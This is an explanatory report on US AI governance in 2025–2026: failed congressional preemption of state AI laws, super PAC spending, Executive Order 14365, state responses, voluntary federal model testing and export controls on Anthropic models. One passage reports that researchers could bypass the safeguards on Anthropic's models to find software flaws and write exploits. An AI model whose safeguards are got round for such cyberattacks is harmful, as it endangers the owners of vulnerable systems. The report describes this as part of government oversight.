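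The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has even less formal power. It is a voluntary group of more than two dozen House members, led by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. If the caucus has an effect, it will probably be by winning Republican votes for these bills.

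### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit but barred it from using the money on elections.

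NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent over $63 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower combined total of $79 million, from a tracker that counts only House and Senate races. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won and two were in races not yet called, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future spent much of its money on races its candidates were likely to win anyway.

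The largest fight was over Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the result. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The network also spent more than $4 million unsuccessfully supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest spending on a competitive race in November.

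Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Even some winners backed by Leading the Future, such as Ben McAdams of Utah, called for federal safeguards. Members of the new Congress therefore have less reason to fear the industry's money, though Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

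That money can be useful without winning elections, because a company that wants no new law needs only one committee chair to delay a bill or 41 senators to block it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Supporters of safety rules will have to find the missing votes among Republicans, but most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

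## Why have attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed so far?

Since 2025, supporters of preemption have tried to attach it to a budget bill, the annual defense bill and a package on children's online safety. Each time, some Republicans joined the Democrats who opposed it. In the first two attempts, supporters offered no specific federal safety rules to replace the state laws. They have since begun to offer some, but neither chamber has voted on exchanging such rules for preemption.

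### The 2025 moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, during a 26-hour markup of the Republican budget bill, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The House then passed the bill 215–214. That vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because Republicans could not vote against it without also voting against President Trump's tax cuts. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she would have voted no had she known the moratorium was in the bill.

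In the Senate, the Byrd rule required the moratorium to have a connection to the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made it a condition of grants from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program to extend high-speed internet. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the revised wording still held all $42 billion "hostage", but Cruz's side said the condition applied only to a new $500 million.

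The condition threatened Republican states too. Texas had the largest BEAD allocation, about $3.3 billion, and an AI law due to take effect in 2026. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach."

Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium on state AI laws their top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Conservative groups argued that differing state laws would crush startups. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy. The Republican senators who objected warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and damage to states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Some also thought their own states'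 AI laws were worth keeping.

One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including ones on children's safety. But a law would be exempt only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies a way to challenge almost any of these laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after it became public. Axios (2025) quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

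Blackburn then joined Cantwell and two other senators in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 early on July 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted for removal, and the only senator against it was Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats wanted the moratorium out, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once those four had decided to vote for removal, the others had little reason to go on record supporting a moratorium that would be removed anyway. Cantwell still saw room for federal law after the vote. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the result would let senators work on "a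 new federal framework".

### The defense bill

Supporters tried again that November with the National Defense Authorization Act. Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led the effort, which targeted rules that New York and California were developing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that Trump publicly urged Congress to put a federal standard in the defense bill or pass one separately.

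Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that the proposal's exact text remained unclear, so members could not tell which state laws they would override or what the federal standard would contain. Democrats opposed the idea, as did several Republican lawmakers and governors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had also lobbied against the moratorium, describes an opposing coalition of state legislators, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers (MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*).

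On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that its supporters were looking at other options (Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). There was no vote, so nobody knows how close the provision came to passing. The bill's managers had little reason to risk its bipartisan support for a provision that had no agreed text. The Senate had rejected a similar idea five months earlier in a bill that needed only Republican votes, which suggests that the choice of bill was not the main problem.

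### What the White House asked for

Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order that, among other things, told his advisers to write recommendations for Congress. The White House published them on March 20, 2026. They cover seven policy areas, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress acts on them.

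Under the framework, states could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be legal without it. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting consumers and children. They could still decide where data centers may be built and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

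Of two law firm analyses, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) calls the preemption "targeted", while *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) calls it broad. Both descriptions are reasonable, depending on which state laws one considers. Most state laws on fraud or on how a state agency uses AI would survive. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois probably would not, because they regulate developers and their conduct before release. A state could still punish a company for lying to consumers about its safety tests, but could not require it to run tests or publish the results.

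The White House offered little in its framework to replace those laws. It wanted Congress to rely on existing agencies and avoid vague standards and open-ended liability, and it proposed no comparable duties for frontier developers. On frontier safety, the framework was therefore close to the 2025 moratorium, but with no end date. It offered more on children's safety, the issue over which Blackburn had left the earlier deal.

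### Blackburn's draft and Cruz's bill

Blackburn released her own draft two days before the White House released its framework. The nearly 300-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would put a duty of care on AI developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to reduce harms caused by their products' design. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she worked with the White House on the text. The draft also included the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, two bills she had long supported. The latter would make AI companies liable for copying a person's voice or likeness without permission.

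Blackburn presented the draft as a way to write Trump's order into law, and contrasted it with "AI amnesty" (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the draft differed sharply from what the White House wanted on preemption. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would override state laws only to the extent that they conflicted with the federal law.

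Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety framework and the federal act doesn't address the subject. The White House proposal would end the state's requirement because it regulates AI development. Under Blackburn's clause, the requirement would survive unless a company persuaded a court that it conflicted with the act. Blackburn's draft thus gave companies new duties without the single national rulebook they had asked for. It also had other provisions likely to divide Congress. It would have ended Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and required audits of some AI systems for political bias.

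The SANDBOX Act, which Cruz released in September 2025 as the first part of a "light-touch" plan, would let AI companies ask for waivers from certain federal regulations for two years at a time, according to Roll Call (2025). It would not override state laws or create safety duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, but it offered nothing to senators who had voted to protect state laws. Blackburn had criticized Cruz and others for trying to limit state regulation without a federal law to replace it, according to Roll Call (2026).

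### Trading children's safety for preemption

By spring 2026 the White House had decided to offer children's online safety legislation in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. PYMNTS describes a week of meetings in which Sacks, Kratsios, Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson discussed how to put both in one package without attracting too much opposition. One idea was to add the NO FAKES Act to win support. Children's safety was a sensible choice because IAPP considered it the top technology priority of Republicans in both chambers.

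In June the White House was negotiating a trade with Blackburn in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws. In return, she would get the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act, according to *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). This came close to meeting the condition she had set a year earlier, that federal protections had to come first.

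Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that lawmakers, advocates and even administration officials, who had very different priorities, resisted the trade. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, one from each party, were trying to put their own children's safety measures into the defense bill. If they succeeded, Congress could pass those protections without preempting state AI laws.

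The House removed much of the remaining incentive to support AI preemption by passing a children's online safety bill without it. In March, its Energy and Commerce Committee had approved a package called the KIDS Act by 28–24. Every Democrat opposed it, partly because it would have stopped states from passing stronger protections for children (Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, 2026). In June, the committee's leaders, Republican Brett Guthrie and Democrat Frank Pallone, agreed on a version that set a federal floor and left out AI preemption, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The House passed it 267–117 on June 29 (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026).

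After that vote, supporters of children's safety legislation had less reason to accept AI preemption in exchange for it. A trade was still possible, because the House bill lacked the duty of care for online platforms that many supporters wanted, and the Senate still had to act. But a month later the Senate had not advanced the bill, and the preemption measure that was supposed to pass with it had no other bill to be attached to.

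### The Senate talks of September 2026

Cruz then joined negotiations over a different kind of deal. He had said he preferred narrow federal action on subjects such as catastrophic risk. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were already working on a catastrophic risk bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Legislative Status*. Cruz planned a committee markup of AI bills for the summer but postponed it on July 29 because the parties had not agreed.

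By September the three senators were discussing a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government might also be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge this in federal court. In exchange, states would be unable to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons (CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products (Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

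These duties would have gone further than any of the three state laws, none of which lets a government block a release. The talks stalled. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cantwell publicly raised her own objections, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a disagreement over how far the bill should go. On September 29, Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators had published no text.

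Even a deal among the senators might not have been enough. Trump said in mid-September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Johnson told AI companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found that Republicans could not agree on an approach and that Democrats seemed willing to wait for the majority they expected to win in November.

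### Opposition to preemption, or to its terms?

| Attempt | What would happen to state laws | What Congress would enact in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years (five in the compromise) | No safety duties | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Preemption of some AI laws, wording unclear | A federal standard with no settled content | Supporters gave up before a vote |
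| Children's safety trade, spring 2026 | Preemption of some AI laws | Rules on children's safety, app stores and digital likenesses | House passed a children's bill without it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Testing, audits and transparency duties | Sponsors narrowed the preemption in July |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | No enforcement of laws on certain catastrophic risks | Duty of care, government testing, power to block a release | Stalled without a published text |

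Unlike the early proposals, the later ones offered something in return for preemption. They did better in that Democrats negotiated over them and one Democrat helped write the June draft, but none has reached a vote. The June draft drew criticism despite its federal duties. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A stricter bill might answer that objection, but members of both parties also objected to the preemption itself, and the sponsors scaled it back before they introduced the FRONTIER Act.

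The KIDS Act offers the best comparison, because the same committee considered two versions within four months. The first limited stronger state laws and got no Democratic votes in committee. The second set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and it got Pallone's support and passed the House easily. The committee may have changed other provisions too, and state laws on children's safety are older and more numerous than those on frontier AI, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the second version won Democrats over without the duty of care they had asked for in March. Protecting stronger state laws seems to have mattered more to them than getting the strictest federal rule.

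Some opponents would accept preemption on narrow terms. Blackburn was willing to negotiate once the deal included federal protections for children. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who criticized the three-year provision, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states (Keith). Under that division, states would give up power over the laws that the FRONTIER Act targets, although Fiefia also plans to reintroduce his own frontier safety bill in Utah.

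Many Democrats may oppose overriding state AI laws even on better terms. House Democrats introduced a bill in March to guarantee that states could pass their own AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update. In October, Politico obtained draft legislation from Anthropic that would require safety frameworks, outside evaluations and incident reports, and would override state rules on the same subjects. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* noted that Democrats were still largely resisting efforts to weaken the laws of California, Illinois and New York. After the election, Trahan moved further in that direction when she rewrote the FRONTIER Act.

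Supporters of preemption also disagree about how much federal regulation to accept in exchange for it. Scalise said in July that House Republican leaders wanted preemption but wanted to avoid "heavy regulation from the government". A bill with requirements strict enough to win over Democrats could therefore lose the Republicans who wanted preemption most.

The record clearly shows that Congress will not override state AI laws without something in return. Neither chamber has voted on a federal ceiling with strong safety duties, so it is unknown whether Congress would reject one. Such a ceiling will probably become harder to pass, because senators defended their own states' laws in 2025 and states have enacted many more since. The technology trade group CCIA counted 131 new state AI laws in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

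## What can the president and federal agencies do without Congress?

President Trump's administration has no general power to cancel state AI laws, so since December 2025 it has used lawsuits, grant money and direct pressure on state legislators. These methods have discouraged some bills, but the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand. The administration has also arranged to test new models before release, and in June 2026 it effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It has not created a standard that binds every frontier developer.

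### The tools in Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order divides the work of opposing state AI laws among several agencies.

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced it on January 9. In April the Justice Department joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views. That filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance, reported by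 Fortune (2026) in June, that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that the frontier safety laws of California and New York would be the most likely first targets. No federal suit against either law appears to have become public by early December. In October, the Justice Department merged the task force into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group deals mainly with foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it will also coordinate the department's own civil suits on AI, so a challenge to a state safety law remains possible.

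The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Commerce could try to include the frontier safety laws in the second group, since they mostly require disclosure. But MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the department missed the deadline, and there is no clear sign that it has published a list since.

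Other parts of the order depend on that list. States with listed laws would lose their "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. That money is for uses other than building networks, such as job training and telehealth. About $21 billion of the program's money remains, though Commerce decided in September to let states spend part of it on more construction. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that on September 30, senators of both parties were still asking for rules on the non-deployment money. So no state appears to have lost this money over an AI law, but states without such laws can't spend theirs either. New Hampshire alone is waiting for nearly $200 million.

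Trump also told every agency to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that make a binding promise not to enforce one.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. It must start within 90 days, counted from when Commerce publishes the list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had until March 11 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. It issued a proposed statement on July 1, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. The order also called for a recommendation to Congress, which became the White House framework of March 2026.

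### Interstate commerce and free speech

Trump claims in the order that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court made that argument hard to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it upheld California's animal-welfare law even though most of the cost fell on pork farmers in other states. The producers also argued that the law's costs outweighed its benefits. That claim failed too, but the justices disagreed about why, and a majority left courts able to weigh costs against benefits in later cases.

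A company that challenged California's SB 53 on these grounds would have a weaker case than the pork producers did. It would have to show that writing a safety framework and reporting incidents is a heavy burden, but the leading companies published frameworks before any law required them. Several of those companies are also based in California, so the costs don't fall only on outsiders. The argument would be stronger if states required incompatible safety tests for the same model, but so far they have mostly copied one another.

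Compelled speech is a more serious objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but courts are stricter when a company must give its views on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation.

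An AI developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it publish opinions about catastrophic risk, on which experts disagree. California could answer that the developer describes its own product and precautions in its own words, and that the law's purpose is to prevent deaths, not to influence public debate. The confidential incident reports look easiest to defend because they resemble the reports drug makers file about side effects. The published framework is more open to challenge. But someone would have to sue, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law, which requires more than California's.

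xAI made a broader claim in its Colorado suit. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), the company argued that an AI model is itself a protected form of expression. If courts accepted this, many rules about how companies build models would need a strong justification. That would apply to federal rules as well, so the administration could win such a case against a state and make it harder for Congress to write a national standard.

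### Grant conditions and agency preemption

Congress controls federal spending, which limits what the president can do with grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created BEAD in 2021, and in July 2025 the Senate removed the provision that would have tied BEAD money to them. Even when Congress sets conditions on a grant, it must state them clearly and keep them related to the grant's purpose. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten BEAD-funded networks, presumably to establish that relation. The connection is weak for the frontier laws, because a duty to report an AI incident has no obvious effect on laying cable.

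A grant condition can still be effective if a state accepts it. The Commerce Department has already added a term to BEAD grants that stops states from enforcing certain laws on net neutrality and broadband prices against companies the grants fund. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reports that consumer groups want Governor Newsom to refuse $1.42 billion rather than accept the term. A similar term on AI would make governors choose between taking the grant money and enforcing their states' AI laws.

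The FTC bases its theory of preemption on the federal ban on deceptive practices. It argues that consumers expect accurate answers from AI, so a company deceives them if it steers its model toward some other goal without telling them, even if a state law requires the steering. The FTC (2026) concluded that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

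However, the company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it does. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, notes that the FTC's own proposal accepts such disclosures if they are clear and repeated. For example, if a state requires the maker of hiring software to correct scores that unfairly disadvantage older applicants, the company can obey both state and federal law by making the correction and telling every employer about it.

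The FTC's statement would also carry little legal weight because it is guidance, not a rule, as the law firm Steptoe points out. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and EFF (2026), a digital rights group, both told the FTC that it has no power to preempt these state laws. EFF added that the FTC would itself violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. Even if courts accepted the preemption theory, it would barely affect the frontier safety laws, which do not tell companies to change their models' answers.

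An FCC disclosure standard would threaten those laws more directly, if the FCC had the power to adopt one. Its authority covers communication by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this includes the safety practices of AI developers. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not override state net neutrality rules in an area it had no authority to regulate.

### Colorado replaces its law

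Colorado is the only state where the law changed after the administration went to court. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, which bans discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, in May 2024. Polis had doubts from the start and later supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and that fall Polis convened a working group to recommend changes.

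The sequence in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) and the Justice Department's announcement covers only five weeks:

- **April 9, 2026:** xAI sues to block the law.
- **April 24:** The Justice Department asks to join the case on xAI's side.
- **April 27:** A federal magistrate judge bars Colorado from enforcing the law.
- **May 1:** Legislators introduce a replacement, SB 189.
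- **May 14:** Polis signs it.

The Justice Department had never joined a case against a state AI law until it joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the law would push companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. In its announcement, the department did not mention interstate commerce, the argument Trump had stressed in his order.

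Colorado's new law omits the old law's diversity exemption and bias audit requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Companies must still document their automated decision tools and tell consumers when a tool materially influences an important decision about them. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. They are due to start on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit might delay them.

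Federal pressure probably affected the timing and details of the rewrite more than the decision to rewrite the law. Polis had been asking for changes for two years, the working group had already made its recommendations, and the old law was weeks from taking effect. The removal of the diversity exemption does closely match the department's complaint. But the judge's order came 18 days after xAI sued, too soon for a full ruling on whether the law was constitutional. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had also said he would not enforce the old law that summer. The case therefore gives little guidance on the frontier safety laws, which also do not regulate discrimination.

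### Pressure on Utah and Virginia

In Utah, the White House intervened against a bill that had not yet passed. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, would have required frontier developers to report incidents and to publish safety plans, child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026). Officials called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but named no provision they objected to. KUER (2026) reports that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not specify them.

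The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the federal government's concerns and promised to move ahead with a narrower bill on companion chatbots, News From The States reports.

Trump's order gave the White House no clear basis for this, because it deals with state laws, not bills. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump in March asking him to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed to the order's exceptions, which include child safety. But those exceptions limit only what the White House could recommend to Congress, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

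Pluribus News reports that Virginia Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026, partly because of the threat to broadband money. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, said in February that AI bills could not advance if they clashed with Trump's order (WHRO, 2026). He turned his own bill, which would have created a certification for trusted AI providers, into a study.

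Hayes told Radio IQ in February that $300 million was at risk, WHRO reports, but by May he put it at $1.48 billion, according to WVTF (2026). The lower figure is probably closer to what the order threatened, because the order covers only non-deployment money and $1.48 billion is about the size of Virginia's whole BEAD allocation. Legislators may have been reacting to a larger threat than Trump had made.

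### Deterrence rather than law

The order has worked mostly by deterring state lawmakers from pursuing AI bills. Hayes cited it as his reason for shelving a bill, and Utah's leaders acknowledged the federal objections before they set HB 286 aside. In Nebraska, state senator Tanya Storer abandoned an AI bill amid similar pressure, according to PYMNTS. In Florida, an AI bill that Republican governor Ron DeSantis had made a priority also stalled. A White House official described the contacts with states as routine coordination, but legislators in several states found them coercive.

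The order's effect was uneven. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and the Illinois House passed its safety bill unanimously in May. Republicans had more reason to avoid a dispute with the White House, and legislators in states with large rural areas had more reason to worry about broadband money. Most bills fail, so it is hard to know how many of the failed bills would have passed without the order.

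Commerce's failure to publish its list may even have helped deter state bills. States can't easily challenge a list that doesn't exist, and legislators anywhere can fear that their bill would put their state on it. But an unused threat becomes less convincing over time. The Daily Signal reports that two Missouri Republicans stalled a bill by state senator Joe Nicola because the state might lose almost $90 million, and that Nicola answered that Texas had passed AI laws without losing anything.

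### Voluntary testing

The administration has had more success getting companies to cooperate with federal testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. CAISI had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports.

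Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, while the FRONTIER Act and the state laws use the number of computing operations. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts set this period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

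The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Trump stated that nothing in the order's section on model releases authorizes mandatory licensing or approval, so a company that skips the process breaks no rule.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it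 turned the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed.

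Commerce thus removed a leading model from the market faster than any legislature could have acted, but its legal authority was doubtful. It relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a worldwide license. Commerce had also never before treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to cloud software was generally not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce lacks that power now.

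One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June 12 order. Commerce has since withdrawn the order, so the court may never decide whether it was lawful. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would be a more direct basis for such an order, but Congress has not enacted them.

### Why these measures may not last

After the summer's emergencies, Trump returned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, he signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The signers, who included the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised strong internal controls and regular meetings to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to put these steps into law. Asked whether the accord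 was legally binding, Trump said it was "morally binding". Senator Mark Warner replied that Trump was asking the companies to regulate themselves. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on Reuters and CNBC, includes both responses.

A company can leave a voluntary arrangement, and a later president can cancel it. A later president can revoke mandatory executive rules almost as easily. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

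Commerce could make a more general rule by publishing export controls with technical thresholds, as Mayer Brown suggests. Every developer whose models crossed the thresholds would face the same requirements, and a future administration would have to amend the regulation to remove those requirements. But export law is meant to keep technology from foreign users, so it would give Commerce little basis for requiring a safety framework or an outside audit from a company that served only Americans.

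## What would the main federal safety bills require, and what would they do to state laws?

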